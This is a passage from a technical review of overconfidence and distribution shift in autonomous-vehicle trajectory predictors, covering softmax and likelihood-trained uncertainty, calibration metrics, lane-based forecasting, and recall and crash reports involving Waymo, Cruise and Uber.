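A predictor usually computes a score $f_k$ for each mode and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two modes, a difference of 2 gives the leading mode a probability of 88%, a difference of 4 gives it 98%, and a difference of 10 gives it 99.995%. In many networks, the scores do not move closer together when the input is unfamiliar.

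Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input, $f(\mathbf{x})=V\mathbf{x}+a$. The proof follows a straight line outwards:

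1. Take an input $\mathbf{x}$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$.
2. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows.
4. Unless the fastest-growing scores share exactly the same rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax gives one class a probability approaching 1.

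The result holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two rows of $V$ are identical. Dividing all the scores by a fixed "temperature", a common way to make a network less confident, does not prevent the overconfidence, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues also show that the problem depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, the scores shrink with distance from the training examples, so the probabilities become almost equal far away.

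The theorem does not let us predict how confident a trajectory predictor will be in a particular strange scene. It assumes a piecewise linear network, but many recent predictors, such as Wayformer and MTR, are transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input with each other. It also concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, whereas traffic inputs are bounded, because the map covers perhaps 100 metres and car speeds are limited. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images for the same reason, as pixel values have a fixed range. A pedestrian in a motorway lane has an ordinary position, speed and heading, and only their combination with the road is new. The theorem does show that unfamiliar input need not flatten the softmax, so if a predictor is to become less certain in unfamiliar scenes, something else in its design has to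 cause it.

### A spread learned from ordinary errors

The ellipses have a similar weakness. In one dimension, the negative log-likelihood of an error $e$ under a forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$-\log p=\log\sigma+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

where $\pi$ is now the circle constant. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a single error, the best spread is $\sigma=|e|$. Over many similar scenes, it is the square root of their mean squared error. If errors in ordinary training scenes are about half a metre, the network learns to output a spread of about half a metre.

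| True error | Spread of 0.5 m | Spread of 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.7 nats | 2.7 nats |
| 6 m | 72 nats | 3.2 nats |

If the scene were in the training data, a penalty of 72 nats would quickly widen the forecast. When the scene is absent, training never applies that penalty, so it doesn't correct the spread the model predicts there. That spread may well be half a metre, since half a metre was right almost everywhere else.

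Suppose instead that 1% of the training scenes have errors of 6 metres, but nothing in the input distinguishes them from the rest. The best single spread is then $\sqrt{0.99\times0.5^2+0.01\times6^2}=0.78$ metres. That is too wide for 99% of scenes and far too narrow for the other 1%, which is the pattern Wang and colleagues describe.

The predicted spread can be wrong even without distribution shift. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) attribute this to the likelihood loss. One term of the loss favours small uncertainty ellipses and the other favours large ones. They argue that a network may learn ellipses that are too small or too large, partly because moving the centre closer to the true position is easier than learning a meaningful covariance. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of flying obstacles, defends the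 same loss, arguing that negative log-likelihood is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best average score.

These claims are compatible. The proof concerns the best possible forecast, while Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues address what a network reaches in practice. For example, a network might fit its training paths to within 0.5 metres but be off by 0.8 metres on new recordings from the same streets. It would have learned a spread of 0.5 metres and would also use that spread for the new recordings.

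Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues test the ellipses with the squared Mahalanobis distance, $d^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$, which measures how far the true position lies from the centre relative to the size and tilt of the ellipse. If the forecast is right, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so 90% of true positions should have $d^2$ below 4.6. They replace the likelihood loss with the gap between the observed and expected distributions of $d^2$, plus a term for the error of the predicted centre. They report more reliable ellipses on two pedestrian datasets.

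*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026), another pedestrian study, instead adjusts the ellipses after training. It lists inputs unlike the training data among the reasons why raw covariances may be biased. To correct them, it learns one inflation factor per time step from 10% of the data, held back for this purpose. These factors can correct an average bias, but they widen the ellipses by the same proportion in familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

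### Little penalty on the leaderboard

Researchers would probably have noticed more of these problems if the usual metrics measured them. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists minADE, minFDE and miss rate as the common metrics. All three penalize a predictor for missing a mode, but they ignore the mode probabilities, as the turning hatchback example showed.

Even scores that use the probabilities can penalize overconfidence too little. When the pedestrian crosses, the Brier penalty is $(1-0.001)^2=0.998$ for the forecast of 0.1% and $(1-0.05)^2=0.903$ for the correct 5%. The 50-fold underestimate raises the penalty by less than 0.1, while minFDE is often above 1. The logarithmic penalty separates the two forecasts more, at 6.9 and 3.0 nats.

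Waymo's challenge ranks entries by mean average precision, which *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) uses to evaluate "confidence calibration". However, average precision depends only on how the forecasts rank by confidence. Squaring every probability would leave the order, and therefore the score, unchanged. The score drops when a wrong path ranks above a right one, but not when all the probabilities are simply too high.

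Some metrics reward overconfidence. One popular metric weights the error of each predicted path by the probability the forecast gives it. Suppose the hatchback goes straight 60% of the time and turns left 40% of the time, and the two paths end 10 metres apart. The correct forecast of 60% and 40% has an average weighted error of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 metres. A forecast that puts 100% on going straight has a lower average error of 4.0 metres.

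### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

Expected calibration error (ECE) directly checks a predictor's probabilities against outcomes. It groups forecasts by their stated probability, compares that probability with how often the forecast event happened, and averages the gaps. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) uses ECE to compare several versions of HiVT, a transformer predictor. The table gives the results on Argoverse 1, the predecessor of Argoverse 2. Evidential training, in which the network also outputs how much evidence supports its forecast, comes in two versions.

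| Version | ECE | minFDE | Final error weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HiVT | 0.04 | 1.07 m | 4.10 m |
| Dropout: repeated runs with random units switched off | 0.05 | 1.10 m | 4.84 m |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.04 | 1.04 m | 4.64 m |
| Evidential, positions only | 0.05 | 1.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Evidential, positions and mode probabilities | 0.00 | 1.01 m | 4.33 m |

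The fully evidential version was almost perfectly calibrated, but its weighted error was 5% higher than that of the version with evidential positions alone. Marvi and colleagues attribute this to the fully evidential version giving a lower probability than overconfident baselines do to the predicted path closest to the true one. Since the weighted error favours overconfidence, the increase may not mean that the predictions are worse.

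The original network's ECE of 0.04 is fairly small too, so calibration on familiar data may not be the main problem, although this average can also hide rare failures. On the street with the bus stop, the gap between the forecast and the true frequency is 0.049. If such scenes made up 1% of a test set, they would add only about 0.0005 to the ECE.

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) measured calibration errors below 10% for two much simpler models that estimate whether a driver will change lanes, and below 6% for the better one. It suggests that the errors are small because the models have low capacity. HiVT's similar figure casts some doubt on that explanation, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. Standard corrections reduced the two simpler models' calibration errors without making the models less accurate.

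*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a simple example of how a predictor can stay confident under a shift. It forecasts the paths of vehicles in nuScenes by extending their current speed and heading, then draws a margin around each forecast, wide enough to contain 90% of the true paths in a calibration set. When the margin was calibrated on vehicles driving straight, it contained only 66.9% of the paths of turning vehicles. The margin was valid for the calibration data, but the method did not widen it for turns.

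In the same experiment, moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the 90th-percentile error (23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other), because the error of such a forecast depends on how vehicles move. The forecast does not use the map, so this result is weak evidence about a learned predictor that does.

### Forecasts that widen in strange scenes

Making every forecast wide would not solve the problem. Compared with a spread of 0.5 metres, a spread of 6 metres adds 2 nats to the loss in every ordinary scene and removes 69 in a scene with a 6-metre error. It therefore lowers the average loss only if more than about 1 scene in 36 has an error that large. A planner that relied on such wide forecasts would also brake for cars that were never going to enter its lane. The forecast has to widen in the scenes where large errors are likely, and several designs attempt this.

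Manas and colleagues replace the last layer of CoverNet with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on distance from the training examples. Each training scene reduces the uncertainty about the scores of similar scenes, and a scene unlike any in the training data keeps the starting level of uncertainty. The predictor then samples many possible scores and averages the resulting probabilities. If a score difference of 4 is certain, the leading mode gets a probability of 98%. If the difference has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, the leading mode's average probability is about 82%.

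This works only if the earlier layers represent unfamiliar scenes differently from familiar ones, so Manas and colleagues constrain those layers to prevent different inputs from producing the same internal features. They report substantially better calibration than earlier methods on nuScenes, in tests that included a change of location. They also train the network on traffic rules first, which may account for some of the gain.

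Evidential predictors instead output an amount of evidence $\alpha_k$ for each mode. The probability of a mode is $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the total evidence. Evidence of 9 and 1 gives the same probabilities as evidence of 90 and 10, but the smaller total means that less evidence supports the prediction. In *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022), Itkina and Kochenderfer use this total to indicate epistemic uncertainty. They name the lack of out-of-distribution examples during training as a central difficulty. This difficulty is serious because the evidence is also a learned output.

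Marvi and colleagues found higher uncertainty in sparsely populated regions of their network's internal representation, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether this holds under distribution shift. High uncertainty and high error also tended to occur in different scenes. The most uncertain scenes involved decisions, such as whether a car would yield to a pedestrian, while the high-error scenes were mainly fast, straight driving, where small mistakes add up over distance.

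Ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing several networks. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, use entropy $H$, which is larger the more widely a forecast spreads its probability:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\text{average forecast}\big)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\text{average of }H\big(\text{each forecast}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}=\text{epistemic}$$

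If every network gives the hatchback a 50% chance of turning, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If half the networks are certain it will turn and the other half are certain it will not, the uncertainty is all epistemic.

Distelzweig and colleagues built three-member ensembles from three existing predictors and tested them on nuScenes. On unaltered scenes, the correlation between total uncertainty and prediction error (minADE) was 0.38 for an ensemble that mixed the predictors, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in error. For single networks, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.27. The researchers then created artificial shifts by reversing or shuffling the target vehicle's history, blanking half of every agent's history, or deleting three quarters of the lanes.

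The mixed ensemble's forecasts did become less certain, with the median of both kinds of uncertainty rising under every shift. The median epistemic uncertainty was higher than in three quarters of the unaltered scenes, except when histories were blanked. But in most of the shifted sets the correlation between uncertainty and error fell, so uncertainty became a poorer guide to which forecasts were wrong. The alterations resemble sensor faults more than unusual traffic, and deleting lanes removes information about where a car can go. Some of the rise in aleatoric uncertainty may therefore be justified.

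*Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an ensemble of seven networks on real places left out of training, using INTERACTION, a dataset of traffic filmed by drones. For a single network, the miss rate rose from 1.96% in familiar places to 6.86% in new ones. The distribution of aleatoric uncertainty had much the same shape in both, with most values around 2.5 nats, so the forecasts did not widen to match the extra misses.

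Epistemic uncertainty rose mainly when vehicles approached a motorway-style exit at high speed. Training included no such exits, and the networks' predictions for these vehicles differed. The correlation between epistemic uncertainty and speed was 0.71 in new places and less than 0.3 in familiar ones. Most cases from new places still had low epistemic uncertainty. This may not be a fault, because more than 93% of the forecasts there were hits and a new roundabout can closely resemble an old one.

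An ensemble helps less with the first cause of overconfidence. If seven networks learn from the same recordings that 1 in 1,000 pedestrians leaves the kerb, all seven will forecast about 0.1% on the street with the bus stop. Because their forecasts are nearly the same, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, even though the forecast is 50 times too low.

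## What happens when a road user is somewhere the model has rarely seen one?

In a spatial shift, a road user is somewhere the model has rarely seen one. Predictors rely heavily on location because drivers mostly follow lanes and pedestrians mostly keep to pavements and crosswalks. This reliance leads to wrong predictions when a car faces the wrong way or a person walks across a motorway.

### Forecasts that start from a lane

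Some predictors take the map as one of several inputs and learn how much to rely on it. Goal-based predictors build the forecast from the map by picking possible end points on the lane centre lines, giving each a probability and then drawing a path to it.

Afshar, Deo and colleagues (2023), in *PBP*, use whole lane paths instead of end points. Their predictor, developed at the automated-driving company Motional, works in four steps:

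1. It selects starting lanes that are close to the road user and run in roughly the direction the road user is facing.
2. From those lanes, it follows the lane graph (the map's network of connected lane segments) and collects about 600 candidate paths.
3. A classifier gives each path a probability, and the predictor keeps a few that differ from one another.
4. For each of these, a network forecasts how the road user will move relative to the path.

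The last step describes each future position with two numbers, the distance $s_t$ along the centre line and the distance $d_t$ to the side of it:

$$\mathbf{p}_t=\mathbf{r}(s_t)+d_t\,\mathbf{n}(s_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}(s)$ is the point $s$ metres along the centre line, and $\mathbf{n}(s)$ is the sideways direction at that point. A car that keeps to its lane has a $d_t$ near zero on both straight roads and bends, so the network does not have to learn every bend separately.

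*Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes GoalNet, a similar predictor from Uber's self-driving division. It starts from every lane within 2 metres of a vehicle's centre and follows each for 80 metres. On nuScenes, its sideways error at longer horizons was 40 to 50% lower than that of earlier predictors.

Both designs include a fallback for road users who leave the lanes. GoalNet adds a mode that belongs to no lane and mostly extends the current motion. In published examples, this mode has a probability of 2% for a car following its lane and 27% for a car swinging around another vehicle, with the lane path still at 73% in the second case. Afshar and colleagues instead train a second network that forecasts without lane paths, and a classifier selects one of the two networks for each road user. If it wrongly selects the lane-based network, the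 planner receives no off-lane forecast, whereas GoalNet always supplies one.

The two fallbacks learn from few examples. Both training procedures label a recorded path as off-lane only if it strays about 5 metres from every candidate path, although a lane is 3 to 4 metres wide. Zhang and colleagues mention pulling onto the shoulder as a typical use for their fallback. But a car on the shoulder is often only about 3.5 metres from the centre of the nearest lane, so it would be labelled as following that lane.

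### Road users who do not fit a lane

Neither study tests cars facing the wrong way or vehicles stopped across lanes, but we can infer what would probably happen from the selection rules.

Suppose a car on a two-way road is driving towards the ego vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane. Afshar and colleagues' first step rejects that lane because it runs against the car's heading. The neighbouring lane runs in the car's direction and is about 3.5 metres away, so the candidate paths may all start there. The forecast would then show the car returning to its proper side and leaving the ego vehicle's lane clear. On a motorway, the opposite carriageway may be too far away to supply any candidate paths, which leaves only the fallback.

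The description of GoalNet's search does not mention heading, so the search would find the lane the car is in and propose a path leading back the way the car came. The network also receives the car's extrapolated motion relative to each path, which should move probability to the fallback if the training data contained enough similar cases.

A lorry that is slowly turning around may stand sideways across two lanes. If its centre is on the line between them, it is about 1.75 metres from each lane's centre line, and GoalNet proposes a path along each. In both forecasts the lorry drives off along a lane, although it would first have to turn 90 degrees. If the planner also represents the lorry as parallel to the forecast path, the lorry will appear to block one lane instead of two.

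A pedestrian on a motorway has no pavement or crosswalk to follow, so the forecast has to rely on the person's recent movement. If the perception software mislabels the person as a vehicle or cyclist, the model instead predicts movement along the lane, even when the person is walking across the road.

For a cyclist on the pavement, the nearest lane is usually the one beside the kerb. If the predictor searches widely enough to find that lane, it could forecast that the cyclist will swerve onto the road, and the ego vehicle would brake unnecessarily. If it searches a smaller area, it finds no lane and may fail to predict that the cyclist is about to ride off the pavement and over the next crosswalk, because a graph of traffic lanes doesn't include that route.

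Models tend to predict that vehicles will follow lanes, but published examples include exceptions. In one failure case in *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024), a car pulls over to park at the roadside, but the model forecasts only that it will keep going ahead. The paper suggests adding visual cues such as turn signals and parking spaces. *LaneRCNN* (2021) shows examples of a predictor built on a lane graph correctly forecasting the motion of a vehicle that does not follow the map. These scenes were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often either outcome occurs.

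### The pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that travel lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

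These details come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Neither car had a passenger, according to Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

In the filing, Waymo states that its software could incorrectly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the towing vehicle instead of tracking behind it. This could happen when the towed vehicle's rearmost axle had a large steering angle. Since the pickup faced backwards, its rearmost axle was presumably the front one, and the turned wheels would have kept pushing it to one side. The pickup stayed at an angle, whereas an ordinary trailer swings out in a bend and then falls back into line.

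Waymo does not report which path its software forecast or with what probability, and the form's field for the cause is marked "not reported". The software may have forecast that the pickup would fall into line behind the tow truck and clear the travel lane, or that it would move in the direction it faced. Either error would fit the collisions, but the documents confirm neither, and they do not show whether the map played a part.

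Waymo attributes the collisions to the forecast. The second collision shows how a very rare scene can cause repeated failures. All 444 recalled vehicles had the affected software, so any of them that met the pickup could have made the same error. Waymo updated the fleet between 20 December and 12 January.

### The bus with a hidden front

A crash with an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, had led to a similar recall earlier that year. On 23 March 2023, the city bus pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front section from the car's sensors. The bus then slowed down, and the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph.

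Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions for the error. The software first had to detect both sections of the bus, the rear section then had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. The software then kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and assumed that the rear would follow it. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* confirms that the car reacted to this prediction instead of to the rear section's actual motion.

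The bus was in an ordinary place and, according to Cruise, behaved reasonably, so this is a spatial shift only in a loose sense. This case resembles the one in Phoenix because the vehicle did not move as a single rigid body. However, treating the bus as an articulated vehicle caused the error here. A predictor that treated the rear section as a separate vehicle would have had a slowing vehicle directly ahead and could have forecast a stop.

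Cruise had released the faulty code to its fleet on 12 January 2023 and replaced it on 25 March. The recall covered 300 units. The company's cars met such buses every day and had driven more than a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. Cruise concluded from its own data and simulations that the problem was exceptionally rare.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's internal record of the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

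Uber's system classified each object it detected, then generated possible paths from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of moving with the traffic. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the system could forecast a crossing from the person's speed and direction if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

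It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The table shows its changing classifications and forecasts.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moves along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
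| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moves along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the class changed, the system stopped using the woman's earlier positions to forecast her path. At a typical walking pace of 1.3 metres per second, she would have moved more than a metre across the road between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, enough to show that she was crossing. With a new class and no history, the system forecast that she would stay where she was. Once a classification had lasted a few tenths of a second, the system applied the goal for that class and forecast that she would move along the lane. No forecast put her in the car's path until the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

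The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the perception software misclassified her and kept changing the class. The forecasting software made this much worse by discarding her track at every change. If it had kept the track, it could have forecast the crossing even with her labelled as a bicycle or "other". The NTSB also found that the design of Uber's system did not take jaywalking into account. Building in such an assumption about where pedestrians cross can have the same effect as training on data that lack jaywalking.

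Even 2.5 seconds before impact, a correct forecast might still have prevented the collision. The recorded speeds imply that the Uber car was then about 48 metres from the impact point. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and its deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second would need about 42 metres to stop. That left just enough room if braking had begun at once. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

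Uber had also programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because the strongest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

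The human supervisor, who was the last safeguard, looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its system, including its failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

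After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. However, it also classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show how much the forecasting changes helped.

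### What less reliance on the map costs

If lanes mislead a predictor about unusual road users, one might remove the map or give it less weight. Experiments give different estimates of how much this would reduce accuracy on ordinary roads. On Waymo's data, a simple network's average error was about 70% higher without the map. In *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025), a comparison on nuScenes, removing the map raised the average error by only 6%, from 1.86 to 1.98 metres, and the final error by 8%, from 3.89 to 4.21 metres. The paper calls this a dangerous over-reliance on maps, but average increases this small are weak support for that claim.

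*Stay on Track* (2023) argues the opposite, that predictors do not use the map enough. Its test scenes add a turn to the road ahead of a vehicle without changing the vehicle's past motion, and existing predictors tend to forecast that the vehicle will leave the road. Describing positions relative to lane centre lines reduced off-road forecasts in such scenes by more than 90% without lowering average accuracy.

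Both complaints can be justified, even for the same predictor. The map is a better guide than a vehicle's recent motion when the road bends, but recent motion is probably the better guide when a pickup sticks out across two lanes. A predictor that always favours one over the other will fail in one of these cases.

Afshar and colleagues measured what lane paths contribute on ordinary roads. They attached different output stages to the same HiVT network and tested them on Argoverse 1. The off-road rate is the share of forecast positions outside the drivable area.

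| Output stage | Off-road rate | minFDE, six paths | Final error, most likely path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free paths, as in the original HiVT | 6.9% | 0.996 m | 2.93 m |
| End points on lanes | 0.8% | 1.095 m | 2.82 m |
| Whole lane paths | 0.4% | 1.008 m | 2.82 m |

Going back from lane paths to free paths would improve minFDE over six paths by about 1%, but it would make the most likely path about 4% less accurate and produce 17 times as many off-road positions. Afshar and colleagues warn that falsely predicting that a car will enter the oncoming lane can make the ego vehicle brake hard, so stray paths are also a safety risk.

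The off-road rate is biased in favour of lane paths, though. It counts every predicted off-road position as a fault, even if the vehicle actually left the road, so a predictor that could never forecast a car off the road would get a perfect score.

*BEVTraj* (2025) and *SIPTraj* (2026) replace the stored map with an overhead view of the surroundings built from sensor data. This preserves information about road edges, which a predictor that receives only tracks has to infer from how other road users move. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out that without a map, a predictor has to rely more on each road user's past motion. That would be a particular problem when the vehicle has only just detected someone, or keeps discarding their history, as happened in Tempe.

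How much the predictor should rely on the map also varies from scene to scene. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) studies maps that the vehicle builds while driving and gives the predictor an estimate of how uncertain each part of the map is. The estimate helped mainly when a vehicle's motion changed abruptly, for example from a straight path to a curve, and could reduce accuracy during steady driving on a straight road.

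The main motive for research on map-free prediction is the cost of making and updating maps. The reported gains are for ordinary traffic, so they don't show whether a map-free predictor would forecast the pickup or the woman in Tempe any better. A predictor that detects lanes with its own cameras can still assign a wrong-way car to one of those lanes. For road users in unexpected places, a more direct remedy is to keep their full track and always give the planner one forecast that continues it, as GoalNet's fallback mostly does. This adds only one path to the output and leaves the lane-based forecasts in place, but it helps only if the planner accounts for the extra path even when its probability is low.

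## What happens when road users behave erratically or break the rules?

Keeping a road user's full track would have helped in Tempe, where the woman had been crossing the road for several seconds before the crash. It helps much less when the shift is in behaviour, because the input can be entirely familiar until the driver runs the light or the pedestrian steps out. Even a predictor that widens its forecast in strange scenes would then get no cue to do so.

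### The last two seconds before a red light

A driver approaching a red light at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) who brakes gently, at 3 m/s², starts braking about 30 metres before the stop line. Until then, drivers who will stop and drivers who will run the light can produce the same track. One second later, a car that has not braked is 3 m/s faster and 1.5 metres further on than one that has, and is only 1.2 seconds from the line.

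Late braking makes the evidence weaker still. Suppose that 2% of the drivers who do stop are still not braking 20 metres before the line, and that drivers who run the light never brake. If a share $r$ of all drivers run the light, the probability that a car still at full speed at the 20-metre mark will do so is

$$P(\text{runs}\mid\text{no braking yet})=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\times0.02}$$

This is about 5% when $r$ is 1 in 1,000 and about 51% when $r$ is 1 in 50. Given the same input with 1.5 seconds left, a predictor that learned the lower rate would therefore assign a probability of about 5% to an outcome that happens about half the time at the higher rate.

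Even this assumes that the predictor receives the state of the light.

### Rare, absent or customary

Traffic rules are useful for prediction because most people follow them most of the time. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that relying on the rules leaves a predictor with fewer possible futures to consider. They also list ways drivers break the rules: speeding, crossing solid lines, turning from the wrong lane, ignoring stop signs and running red lights. A predictor can get such behaviour wrong for several reasons, which need different remedies.

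| Reason | Driver | Pedestrian | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is rare in training | Runs a red light | Runs out between stopped cars | More examples, or more weight on the existing ones |
| It is absent from training | Reverses along a motorway exit | Crawls across a lane | Artificial examples, or a forecast limited only by physics |
| It is normal here but was not in the training cities | Turns left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes | Walks into slow traffic without waiting for a gap | Local recordings |

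Rare behaviour has little influence on training because the loss is averaged over all examples. If one example in 1,000 contains a red-light runner and its loss is 20 times the usual one, it contributes about 2% of the total. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes a similar problem in a network that drives the ego vehicle, where examples of braking and pulling away at traffic lights are rare. To correct this, the paper gives those examples more weight and trains the network to recognise the light and the stop line.

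With both changes, the share of red-light stops that overshot the line fell from 7.3% to 6.8%. The final position error fell by 7% in traffic-light scenes and 8% elsewhere, which means much of the benefit was not specific to traffic lights.

Giving rare behaviour extra weight in training makes a trajectory predictor overestimate how often it happens. If training counts each red-light runner 20 times, the network learns that about 2% of drivers run the light when the true figure is 0.1%. It is then more likely to predict the path of a driver who runs the light, but someone has to correct the probabilities afterwards.

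Local custom is a conditional shift, so adding weight to the old recordings doesn't help.

### The Prius in the right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn, meaning that oncoming traffic had no red light. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the car had signalled and started on green. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, travelling at about 40 mph where the limit was 25 mph.

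According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right into the road the Cruise car was entering, and that the two would collide head-on. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard. The Prius then left the turn lane, went straight through the junction and struck the Cruise car's rear right side. The Cruise car had stopped before completing its turn, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Car Crash Under Review*. *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash* (Hope, 2022) reports that the crash injured two people.

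Cruise argues that the forecast was reasonable because the Prius was in the right-turn lane. The lane did suggest a right turn, but the car's speed was evidence against one. A car turning right at a city junction follows a curve with a radius of perhaps 10 metres. At 40 mph, that would take a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times gravity and far beyond what ordinary tyres can provide. To turn at a sideways 4 m/s², the Prius would first have had to slow to about 14 mph, which takes about 20 metres of braking at 7 m/s². Once it was within 20 metres of the turn and still travelling at 40 mph, going straight was much more plausible than turning.

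Cruise does not report how far away the Prius was when the software made its forecast, or whether the forecast also included a path going straight. If the forecast came early, the Prius could still have turned right, so the input was ambiguous and braking was the right response to only one of the two possible paths.

Most of this account comes from Cruise. In July 2022, a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database noted that nobody could independently verify the Prius's speed and lane, and that a police spokesperson could not find an incident report. However, Cruise's filing in late August quotes a police report that named the Prius as the "party at most fault" for driving too fast in a right-turn-only lane.

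Cruise switched off unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced its operating area until it installed new software on 6 July. Cruise says the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The recall covered 80 vehicles. In an earlier version of the filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise explains that NHTSA had suggested informing the public through a recall notice.

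Cruise also points out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 22,000 turns to 1 in 4.9 million. The figure also counts only crashes, and the software may have made the same wrong forecast many times without crashing when the other driver was further away, slower or quicker to react.

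### Errors that follow the map

The forecast for the Prius followed the lane markings, and a recent predictor fails in a similar way. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) divides each path into 1.5-second segments and compresses each into 24 numbers. Its network predicts the next set of numbers from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. After each segment, it looks up the lanes and road users around the new position. Its minFDE on the Argoverse 2 test set is 1.17 metres, within a centimetre of the best result listed in the paper.

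Xu and colleagues published a selection of cases with large prediction errors. In most of them, the network forecast the path that best fitted the lanes, but the driver committed to a direction late or did something less common. They picked the cases by hand and give no counts, so we can't infer what share of all large errors has this cause.

They did count errors on turns. In 3,007 of the 24,988 validation cases, the heading changed by at least 45 degrees over the six-second forecast.

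| Predictor | minFDE, sharper turns | minFDE, other cases | Miss rate, sharper turns | Miss rate, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.37 m | 1.10 m | 36% | 13% |
| DONUT | 2.01 m | 1.07 m | 31% | 12% |
| MoCAR | 1.99 m | 1.07 m | 28% | 12% |

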